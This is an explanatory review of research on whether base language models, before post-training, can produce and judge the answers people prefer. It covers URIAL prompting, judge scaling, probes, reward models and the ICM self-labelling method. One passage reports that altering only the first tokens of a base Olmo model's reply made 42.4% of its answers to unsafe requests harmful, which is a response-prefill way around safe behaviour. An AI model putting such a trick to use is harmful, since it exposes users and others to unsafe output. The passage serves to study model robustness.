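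The prompt causes part of the second-turn problem, because each of URIAL's examples ends after one reply. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original examples and adding three two-turn conversations raised it to 6.71, still about a point below the post-trained model's 7.73.

Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the model always took its top-ranked token, and added a penalty for repetition. With those settings and no examples, base Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the post-trained version. The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, while the post-trained model did about equally well at every temperature setting. A base model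 can thus rank a helpful answer near the top without usually writing it, and post-training makes that answer the usual one.

The examples mainly show the model what an answer looks like. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 with no examples, 6.95 with URIAL's three examples, and 6.83 with only the answers from those examples. With only the questions, it scored 4.48. Random extra examples stopped helping after 10 to 30, but three examples that the researchers picked by trial and error raised the score to 7.81. The post-trained model scored 8.27.

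*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) extended the comparison to smaller models, using Lin and colleagues' requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The table below shows their English results (on a scale of 1 to 5, excluding safety scores) alongside the two-turn averages from MT-Bench. Each cell gives the score with URIAL, then the score of the post-trained version.

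| Models | Source | Smaller model | Larger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | Zhao and colleagues | 4.83 / 6.53 | 7.11 / 7.20 | 1.70 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Zhao and colleagues | 5.75 / 7.86 | 6.40 / 8.74 | 2.11 → 2.34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B | Ponce and Etchegoyhen | 2.70 / 4.20 | 3.85 / 4.62 | 1.50 → 0.77 |
| EuroLLM, 1.7B and 9B | Ponce and Etchegoyhen | 2.96 / 3.28 | 4.27 / 4.29 | 0.32 → 0.02 |

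Prompted models improved with size in all four rows, and the gap shrank in three. It shrank in the last two rows partly because scores close to 5 have little room to differ. In the Llama 3 row, the first-turn gap narrowed slightly, from 1.45 to 1.25, but the second-turn gap grew from 2.77 to 3.42.

The gap also depends on how good the post-training was. EuroLLM's post-trained version had instruction tuning but no preference training, and at 9 billion parameters the prompted base model nearly matched it. The post-trained Llama models had both, and Ponce and Etchegoyhen suspect that this explains their larger lead over the prompted base models. *RIDE* (2025) reports that better-chosen examples let base Mistral-7B-v0.1 beat its post-trained version on three datasets, but that version was relatively weak, with a first-turn score of 7.31 on MT-Bench compared with 8.06 for its successor.

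Average scores also obscure unusable answers. Ponce and Etchegoyhen counted outputs that never ended or that contained unrequested computer code. With URIAL, these made up 13.4% of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's outputs, down from 23.75% without examples.

The same study gives weak evidence that prompting may come closer to instruction tuning in languages with more training text. English made up half of EuroLLM 9B's training data, and French and Spanish about 6% each. The gap between URIAL and instruction tuning was 0.02 in English, 0.32 in French and 0.36 in Spanish. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the gap was no larger in French than in English.

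### Newer base models

Tests of newer base models mostly use mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. These tests are harder to interpret because pretraining text now often includes material that resembles post-training data.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models 500 maths questions with no other text and checked whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 685 billion, answered least often of all the models tested. This is evidence against the claim that size alone makes models answer by default. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the models on questions joined to their answers. Conventional prompts lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores. It averaged 38.2%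 on five maths benchmarks with the bare question, 23.8% with four worked examples and 0.0% with a template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) also found that examples don't always help. Base Qwen3-8B solved 97.7% of grade-school maths problems at least once in 20 attempts without examples, and 93.0% with them. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model followed the older pattern of improving with examples, rising from 56.7% to 73.9%. Counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds measures what a model can do more than what it usually does.

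The smallest effective prompt so far may be two tokens long. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 42% to 78% when each response had to begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". A version trained by reinforcement learning reached 75%.

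The cue works because of the training data, as "okay" opened 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in Olmo's midtraining mix. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the mix and retrained the model, accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening word rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. They found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, so a short prompt evidently can't be relied on to bring out reasoning in every base model.

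On tasks that require tools, base models' scores depend on how much the test helps with format. *ContractBench* (2026) reports a score of 0% for every base model it tested, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and attributes good performance to post-training. But all its tasks require tool calls in a set format that base models haven't learned, so a score of zero is weak evidence about their other abilities. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), which uses a method designed for base models, MiMo-V2.5-Base succeeded on 42% or 44% of first attempts, depending on the opening text. Four base models also ranked in the same order after light instruction tuning.

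*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) finds that base models' scores on multiple-choice tests correlate only weakly with how well the models follow open-ended instructions after post-training. Size can also be a poor predictor, since Qwen3-4B-Base outperformed the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B-Base after reinforcement learning.

A base model's good behaviour when prompted can also be fragile. Wang and colleagues gave the Olmo base model 200 unsafe requests and changed only how its response began. Only 0.2% of its responses were harmful with the opening that had helped in maths, compared with 42.4% when the opening was "Okay" followed by a comma, with no full stop or blank line before it.

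## Do larger models judge better which answer people prefer?

A base model can ruin a reply in the first few words it writes, but in a test of judgement it is given two finished replies and only has to choose between them.

Researchers can ask a model which reply is better, fit a probe to its activations, or train it into a reward model. Asking needs no explicit feedback, a probe usually needs some labels, and a reward model needs thousands or millions of them. If larger models judge better, that is stronger evidence about pretraining when researchers only ask base models than when they train reward models.

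### Asking the model to choose

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters could pick the better reply in each of 438 pairs. Of these pairs, 221 were the HHH comparisons from 2021. Models could by then get well over 90% of those right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Each pair became a multiple-choice question, and the model's answer was whichever option, "(A)" or "(B)", it assigned the higher probability.

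Accuracy rose with model size but stayed below that of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements. Writing out reasoning before answering helped the larger models considerably, and averaging five samples of reasoning helped a little more. Based on these trends, Bai and colleagues expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to compete with the reward models.

It is not clear how much of this was due to pretraining alone. The figure's caption describes the judges as pretrained language models, but the main text says the judge was either a pretrained model or one trained by reinforcement learning on human judgements of helpfulness. When the researchers later used written reasoning to label training data, they chose the helpfulness-trained model because it reasoned better. If they did the same here, only the results without written reasoning show what models learn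 from pretraining alone.

The comparison may also understate the reward models' remaining lead. They learned from crowdworkers who had tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", but the evasive reply counted as the worse one in some of the new pairs. The test also had only 438 questions. At 80% accuracy, that gives a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points either way, so a small difference between two neighbouring model sizes could be chance.

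Bai and colleagues also asked models whether the assistant in a conversation had behaved harmfully. They used 254 conversations that two people had both rated at an extreme, so the task was easier than most real judgements. Worked examples and written reasoning both improved accuracy. On the HHH pairs, a 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave an 80% probability were right roughly 80% of the time.

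A more recent test shows that the trend depends on whose judgements the model has to match. Galatolo and Beloucif gave instruction-tuned models a set of criteria and asked them to choose between replies. GPT-4 had labelled the Nectar and UltraFeedback datasets, and people had labelled HH-RLHF.

| Judge | Nectar | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 49.8% | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
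| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.7% | 54.4% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.0% | 63.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 89.9% | 71.2% | 47.2% |

Larger judges agreed much more often with GPT-4 but no more often with people. The models come from three families, so they differ in more than size, and HH-RLHF has noisy labels. Noise can't fully explain the result, though, because probes on the same dataset reached 57% to 62% accuracy. Newer models may rate evasive replies lower than the crowdworkers did. A rising score on labels written by a model may show only that larger models' ratings are getting closer to that model's, not to people's.

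### Moral dilemmas

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested how models choose between outcomes instead of replies. It covered 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare.

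The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as the ages of the people involved and whether they are crossing legally. Takemoto measured how much each factor shifted a model's choices. For example, if a model spares young people 70% of the time and elderly people 30% of the time, age has an effect of 0.4. The nine effects form a point in nine-dimensional space, and the distance D between that point and the human average measures how much the model's priorities differ from people's.

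With S as the number of parameters, the best fit was

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by 21% (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). Halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters. Size accounts for half of the variation on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.50). The sizes of the proprietary models are published estimates.

This trend is weak evidence about pretraining. Takemoto preferred instruction-tuned or chat versions because base models often respond unreliably to conversational prompts, so probably few or none of the 75 configurations were base models. Developers may also put more post-training work into their largest models. Adding the release date didn't improve the fit, which suggests that better training methods don't explain the trend. However, 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which is too short a period to rule out that explanation.

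Some of the improvement may come from larger models answering more consistently. A model that chose at random would have nine effects close to zero, far from the human average, because people have strong preferences, such as for sparing humans over pets. Any model that began to apply the obvious considerations consistently would move closer to that average. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, and the advantage was greatest for small models, which fits this explanation.

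### Probing for wellbeing

Probes avoid having to get a model to answer. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of how pleasant an experience is. They used the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements. This part has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. In one pair, someone buys a toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums. English-speaking crowdworkers had ranked the scenarios by how pleasant a typical person from the US would find them.

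The researchers turned each scenario into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the embeddings varied most, without looking at the labels. They needed the labels for little more than determining which end of that direction was pleasant.

This was enough for 73.9% accuracy with text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model. BERT-large, an older Google model, had reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set. So pleasantness appears to be a salient concept in the OpenAI model that can be found with very few labels. The best result with 300 directions was 81.8%, but fitting a classifier to that many directions relies much more on the labels.

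Freire and colleagues compared models of different sizes within four families: Microsoft's DeBERTa, Sentence Transformers, OpenAI and Cohere. Accuracy with 300 directions never fell as models in a family grew, but with one direction it could fall, as it did for DeBERTa. An earlier account of the work, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), also reported that DeBERTa's accuracy with ten directions rose and then fell as the model grew, perhaps because the classifier overfitted on the largest model.

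The researchers trust the trend with 300 directions more because it depends less on the wording of the prompt, though it also depends most on labels. It shows that larger models contain more usable information about pleasantness, but the results with one direction show that this information isn't always easier to find without labels in larger models.

These models aren't strictly base models. OpenAI trained its embedding models further so that related texts would have similar embeddings, and DeBERTa reads text in both directions instead of predicting the next token. The dataset also helps, because when two scenarios differ mainly in how pleasant they are, pleasantness is likely to be one of the largest differences between their embeddings. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such data is itself a form of supervision. A pleasant event also differs from a helpful answer, since a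 doctor's most useful reply may be bad news.

Probes that predict which reply people actually prefer are less accurate, and their results depend on details of the method. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) studies Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs its text through the same layers four times. On HH-RLHF, a probe was 55.5% accurate on the base model and 56.5% and 57.0% accurate on two post-trained versions, and only the larger gain was clearly more than chance. Changes to the procedure, including no longer cutting off the end of long texts, raised accuracy on the first post-trained version to about 61%, a bigger gain than post-training gave.

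Probes score much higher when the human labels are clearer. On MT-Bench, where human judges agreed with one another 80% of the time, Maiya and colleagues found that probes of post-trained models reached an F1 of about 0.8, whether or not the probes were fitted with labels. F1 is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

### Pretraining a reward model on votes

Reward models allow a different test, because larger base models should learn more from the same number of judgements if they know more about what people prefer. In 2021, Askell and colleagues ran this test with an extra training stage, which they called preference model pretraining. Their models learned to score the better text higher in millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, after ordinary pretraining and before training on a small set of judgements.

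They then trained the models on several other tasks, including choosing between summaries, completing everyday descriptions sensibly and judging ethical questions. With 500 pairs from each task, the extra stage significantly improved models with more than about 1 billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models benefited less. Larger models evidently learned something general from the votes, since most of these tasks have little in common with Stack Exchange answers.

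Askell and colleagues found that what a model learned from rankings carried over better when they replaced each ranked pair with two simpler comparisons. If people had preferred answer A to answer B, the model learned to score A higher when it was labeled good than when it was labeled bad, and to do the reverse for B. On average, this raised accuracy by 5 percentage points after later training on 500 pairs and by 2 points after training on 5,000. They suspected that a model trained on one community's rankings has to unlearn some of them before it can learn another's.

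Votes are a borderline case of explicit feedback, but training on them in this way does count. The results can therefore show how much a larger model gains from feedback, but not what it would do without any.

### Fifteen million pairs

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They built 15 million pairs, about 30 billion tokens in total, from Stack Exchange votes, counting the asker's acceptance of an answer as an extra vote. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs.

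The subject of the votes made little difference to how well the models judged answers. In a preliminary test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from across Stack Exchange matched human choices on general chat questions 62.8% of the time, and a model trained only on pairs from the mathematics site scored 62.9%. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, they scored 84.4% and 83.3%. Votes about mathematics can hardly teach a model what makes good travel advice. The more natural explanation is that the model had already learned something general about what makes a good answer, and training on the votes brought it out. The votes could also have taught it to favor qualities that matter in any subject, such as care and completeness.

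The main results depended on the type of test:

| Type of test | How the better answer was decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | The other answer had a planted error or missed the point | Loss fell steadily with more training at every size |
| Objective | A known solution or a program could check it | The 1.5B model failed to improve on any test, the 7B model improved weakly on two, and the 72B model improved on all six |
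| Subjective | Website users, trained annotators or GPT-4 chose it | More training didn't help at any size, and 7B and 72B did about equally well |

Objective tests measure knowledge as well as judgement, because picking the right answer to a chemistry question requires some knowledge of chemistry. Subjective tests come closest to measuring how well a model judges what people prefer, and on these the 72-billion-parameter model had no clear advantage over one a tenth its size.

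### Does style explain the flat results?

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat subjective results largely to style. Raters often like long, heavily formatted answers, but the reward models relied less on length and formatting as they grew and trained on more data. Early in training, the models picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure stayed roughly constant while the second kept rising. A model that relies less on length will agree less often with raters who favor longer answers.

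To test this explanation, the researchers adjusted for style. For each pair they took the difference D between the reward model's two scores, together with the differences Z in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They combined them as

R = αD + βZ

and chose the weights α and β that best predicted the raters' choices. Each style difference is relative to the total, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens differ by (300 − 100) / (300 + 100) = 0.5 before a final rescaling. If raters reward length, β can account for it, and the reward model doesn't lose marks for ignoring it.

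After this adjustment, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-labelled tests, though still slightly worse on the one labelled by GPT-4. Style had therefore hidden some of the benefit of size. In another test, reward models chose the best of 256 answers to each question, and another AI model judged the results. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, the 72-billion-parameter model's choices were clearly better. On AlpacaEval, where the instructions don't mention concision, the difference appeared only after an adjustment for style.

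But style can't be the whole explanation, because more training still didn't improve the subjective results after the adjustment. Wang and colleagues leave this as an open question. The adjustment also made almost no difference on HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labelled. If style were the main obstacle, the reward models should have kept improving on that set even without the adjustment, but they didn't.

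Disagreement among raters probably matters too. Suppose 70% of people would choose the better answer in every pair. A perfect model would give that answer a probability of 70% and have an average loss of 0.61, hardly better than the 0.69 of a coin flip. A model that gave the better answer 95% every time would have a loss of 0.93, worse than the coin flip. Loss can therefore stay flat or rise while a model's judgement improves. Fitting α corrects for this kind of overconfidence by rescaling the scores, so overconfidence can't explain why the trend stayed flat after the adjustment. But fitting α can't remove the disagreement among raters, which leaves little room for any model to improve.

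### Same judgements, different starting models

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on three existing sets of preference data, without the 15 million votes, which makes model sizes simpler to compare. The table shows style-adjusted accuracy for models trained on the smallest set (HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs) and the largest (RLHFlow, about 800,000).

| Test | HelpSteer2, 7B → 72B | RLHFlow, 7B → 72B |
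|---|---|---|
| Human choices between chat answers | 63.3% → 64.8% | 66.2% → 68.1% |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6% → 70.2% | 68.0% → 79.0% |
| Spotting well-written but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 78.9% → 83.1% | 83.4% → 87.9% |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 72.7% → 69.4% | 62.9% → 60.5% |

Reward models with ten times as many parameters were 7 to 11 percentage points better at recognising correct answers to knowledge questions, but only 1 to 2 points better at matching human choices. The larger models did worse on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues call the starting models only "Qwen2.5 models", so these may not have been base versions, and we can't use the results to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

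Larger reward models can still be more useful for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests reward models that give their verdicts as text. It used these judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to train models with 4 billion. When the judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, doubling the judge's size raised the trained model's rating by about 136 Elo points, enough to win 69% of comparisons against the model trained with the smaller judge. Judges that reasoned first also improved with size, but less regularly, and an 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed one with 14 billion.

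Better data can make up for a large difference in size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on carefully selected preference data, beat one with 70 billion on five of seven benchmarks. The starting model also matters. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by the model they started from, or by closely related models, even after accounting for differences in training data. This bias would raise a reward model's accuracy only if people also preferred those models' answers.

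*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of base and post-trained starting models. It compares the RewardBench results of reward models trained in the same way from several versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Starting model | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
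| Base model | 93.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% | 72.9% |
| After instruction tuning (Tulu 3) | 95.3% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Meta's post-trained version | 95.3% | 68.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |

The base model needed little besides the shared preference data to recognise a good ordinary reply. But it did barely better than chance on hard chat, which includes replies designed to mislead a judge, and it was about 20 points behind on safety. Since all three models had the same number of parameters, the gap shows that studies comparing finished models could easily mistake differences in post-training for an effect of scale.

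Instruction tuning closed the gap without any judgements of paired answers, so the base model could learn what it lacked from examples of good responses. Ahrabian and colleagues found that the preference training stages after instruction tuning made the model a slightly worse starting point for a reward model, lowering the reward model's score by 3% to 5%.

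## Can a base model supply its own preference labels?

Instruction tuning made a base model a much better starting point for a reward model, but the reward model still learned from labelled pairs. If pretraining has already taught a model what people prefer, it might be able to label the pairs itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tried this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM gives a base model claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" and searches for the set of True and False labels that fits together best, without using any correct labels.

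### Labels that predict one another

ICM scores a labelled dataset D on two things. Mutual predictability is how well the model can guess each label from all the others:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The algorithm puts the other labelled claims in the prompt and reads off the probability the base model gives yᵢ. The total is high when a single rule the model has learned explains the whole set.

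Some useless sets also do well. If every label is True, each one is easy to guess from the rest. The other part of the score, I(D), therefore counts contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. The full score is

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts. Wen and colleagues illustrate it with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
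2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means getting a program to pass its automatic checks without making it work properly. Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do claims 3 and 4. The table gives scores for four of the sixteen possible labellings, using invented probabilities and an α of 50, the researchers' usual starting value. The formula counts each contradiction twice, once for each claim in the pair.

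| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | α P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third row does badly because no single idea of harm makes lying worse than honesty and also makes hacking tests better than writing correct code. The second row reverses every correct label, but it is also coherent, because someone ranking actions by how harmful they are would choose those labels. Only the word "harmless" in the claims is evidence against them.

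The all-True row scores highest in this example because a small gain in predictability outweighs both contradictions when α is 50. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so ICM repairs them directly as well. When two labels conflict, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and chooses the one with the highest score.

ICM uses a search inspired by simulated annealing because two thousand claims have too many possible labellings for any computer to check. The search accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, repairs any contradictions and recalculates U. If U rises, it keeps the change. If U changes by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where the temperature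 T is 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n) at step n, with a floor of 0.01. A change that lowers U by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the first step and a 21% chance at the thousandth.

The search can revisit claims it has labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

### How good were the labels?

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned base models on the labels ICM found and tested them on new examples. They used Llama-3.1-8B for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with right and wrong solutions. They used Llama-3.1-70B for TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and for Alpaca, the only preference task, which pairs two replies to the same request.

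| Task | Base model, no examples | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on GPT-4o labels | Trained on human or benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |

Each human training label for Alpaca came from one crowdworker, while each test label was the majority view of four people. The test had 933 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. We can more safely conclude that ICM matched the crowd labels than that it beat them.

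The researchers tested whether base models tolerate bad labels so well that any set as accurate as ICM's would have worked. They made label sets with the same accuracy but random errors, and models prompted with these did substantially worse. Unlike random errors, ICM's errors probably reflect the model's own idea of a good answer. This suggests that ICM's labels follow a coherent rule, though not necessarily the one people use.

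With ICM, the model was also better than human annotators at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the annotators. But authorship is a matter of fact, and a model can't outperform people in the same way at knowing what they prefer.

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of size by comparing the two Llama models on TruthfulQA. ICM fell moderately short of the benchmark's own labels with 8 billion parameters and roughly matched them with 70 billion. This fits the hypothesis, but Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that the test leaked information about the correct labels. Its consistency rule required two answers to a question to share a label whenever the answer key gave them the same one. For example, one question asks for the biggest European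 city that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong. A model that was sure London was wrong could use the rule to label the other three correctly. A larger model is more likely to be sure of at least one answer, so the leak may have helped it more, though the Alpaca result doesn't have this problem.

### One example with a random label

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested how much of ICM was necessary. On Alpaca, they gave the 70-billion-parameter base model one example with a randomly chosen label. This brought its accuracy to within 1 percentage point of what it achieved when prompted with correctly labelled examples. The example evidently showed the model what the task was, and the label hardly mattered.

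So the base model's 50% score without examples is weak evidence of what it had learned. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which makes Llama models more likely to produce a number next. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space slightly improved the scores without examples, and improved the scores with randomly labelled examples more.

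These findings strengthen the claim that a large base model can recognise the answer people prefer, because it needs so little help. They also make ICM look less important. A simpler method feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples and removes contradictions. With prompting, this method closed 83% to 100% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. With fine-tuning, it closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the model before fine-tuning and the model fine-tuned on correct labels.

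Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM on Alpaca, despite confirming their settings with its developers. Its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 claims. Someone without correct labels to check against wouldn't know when to stop labelling.

More data favoured explicit feedback. When the researchers increased the training sets from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, models trained on correct labels improved by roughly 10 percentage points. Models trained on their own labels mostly didn't improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. A few thousand human labels may mostly bring out what the model has already learned, but tens of thousands seem to teach it something new.

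### An assistant trained on its own labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant from the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The conversations were too long to fit many into one prompt, so they instead divided the data into groups, fine-tuned the model on all but one group, and used the fine-tuned model to relabel the remaining group. When two labels contradicted each other, they kept the one with the higher probability.

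The base model labelled 5,000 pairs of outputs by judging whether the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" was true. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-quality human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant, with 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on maths, code and instruction-following tasks.

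The two assistants had the same average score. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were especially good. It also learned up to 2.5 times as fast on chat.

A production reward model built on Claude 4 Opus gave these scores, so the equal averages reflect how well the assistants met Anthropic's standards, as that model had learned them, rather than which assistant people would choose.

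The researchers also tested reward models built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet directly on RewardBench, and the results were less favourable to the hypothesis. With 5,000 pairs, ICM's average accuracy was 69% for Haiku, slightly better than training on human labels, and 79% for Sonnet, which was worse than training on human labels. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models were close to chance, while Sonnet trained on human labels reached 66%. Sonnet was better than Haiku at labelling pairs, but it also learned more from human labels. If human labels mattered less as models improved, ICM should have compared better with human labels for Sonnet than for Haiku.

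Human labels are expensive, so it may be fairer to compare a few of them with many free labels from the model itself. Training on 5,000 labels that the model generated with ICM beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet.

### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions, using four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On a sample of everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM matched the human answer at least 81% of the time with every model. It did better than prompting the post-trained versions of the same models.

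ETHICS, the collection from which Freire and colleagues took their pairs of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, gave more varied results:

| ETHICS task | Llama-3.1-8B, before → with ICM | Llama-3.1-70B, before → with ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Is this action clearly wrong? | 65% → 86% | not given |
| Is this excuse or claim to fair treatment reasonable? | about 58% → 80% | under 80% → 94% |
| Which experience is more pleasant? | 52% → 60% | 76% → 82% |

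With ICM, the larger Llama model scored about 12 percentage points higher on average than the smaller one. But OLMo2, with 13 billion parameters, did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so size wasn't the only thing that mattered. The task most like a preference comparison, choosing the more pleasant of two experiences, was the hardest for all four models. These scores are probably higher than they would be on contested questions, because ETHICS excludes scenarios on which annotators disagreed.

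Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the models 8,094 statements that a particular group has, or should have, a particular human right. The base models answered 12% of them wrong, their post-trained versions 10%, and ICM 4%. This is weaker evidence for ICM than it seems, because the correct answer is always to affirm the right. ICM's characteristic failure is to give everything the same label, which could produce a perfect score on this test.

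### Poems about the sun

The base model labelled the pairs in all these experiments, but people chose the wording that defined the preference. To show how much the labels depend on that wording, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They made pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned it, and asked Llama-3.1-70B only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance at identifying the poem that mentioned the sun.

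A model of this size can presumably tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but it failed because nothing in the task pointed to that feature. Salience therefore depends on the question as well as the model. Asking which poem is "better" points the model to whatever people usually mean by a better poem. A base model can supply labels for widely shared preferences with familiar names, but not for one person's unstated taste or a company's private rules. Wen and colleagues expect that people will still write the principles and check that a model interprets them as intended.

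*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why ICM works. It argues that searching for coherent labels amounts to preferring those that are easiest to describe given what the model learned in pretraining. It calls the search unsupervised, but calls the full pipeline semi-supervised because that includes pretraining. On this account, ICM can't introduce a preference that pretraining left out.

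### Coherent about what?

Even when the wording is clear, coherent labels may follow some other concept. This objection predates ICM. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which fits a probe to a model's activations without labels. The researchers append "Yes" and then "No" to a question, and the probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

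[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that favours neither version and gives both 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two of 0.5 have 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for prompting the models and 83.7% for probes fitted with labels. For GPT-J, a base model, accuracy rose from 56.0% with prompting to 61.7% with the probes. In one case, when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly. But these questions were about facts, topics and sentiment, and when Wen and colleagues tried the method on Alpaca's preference pairs, it reached only 53%.

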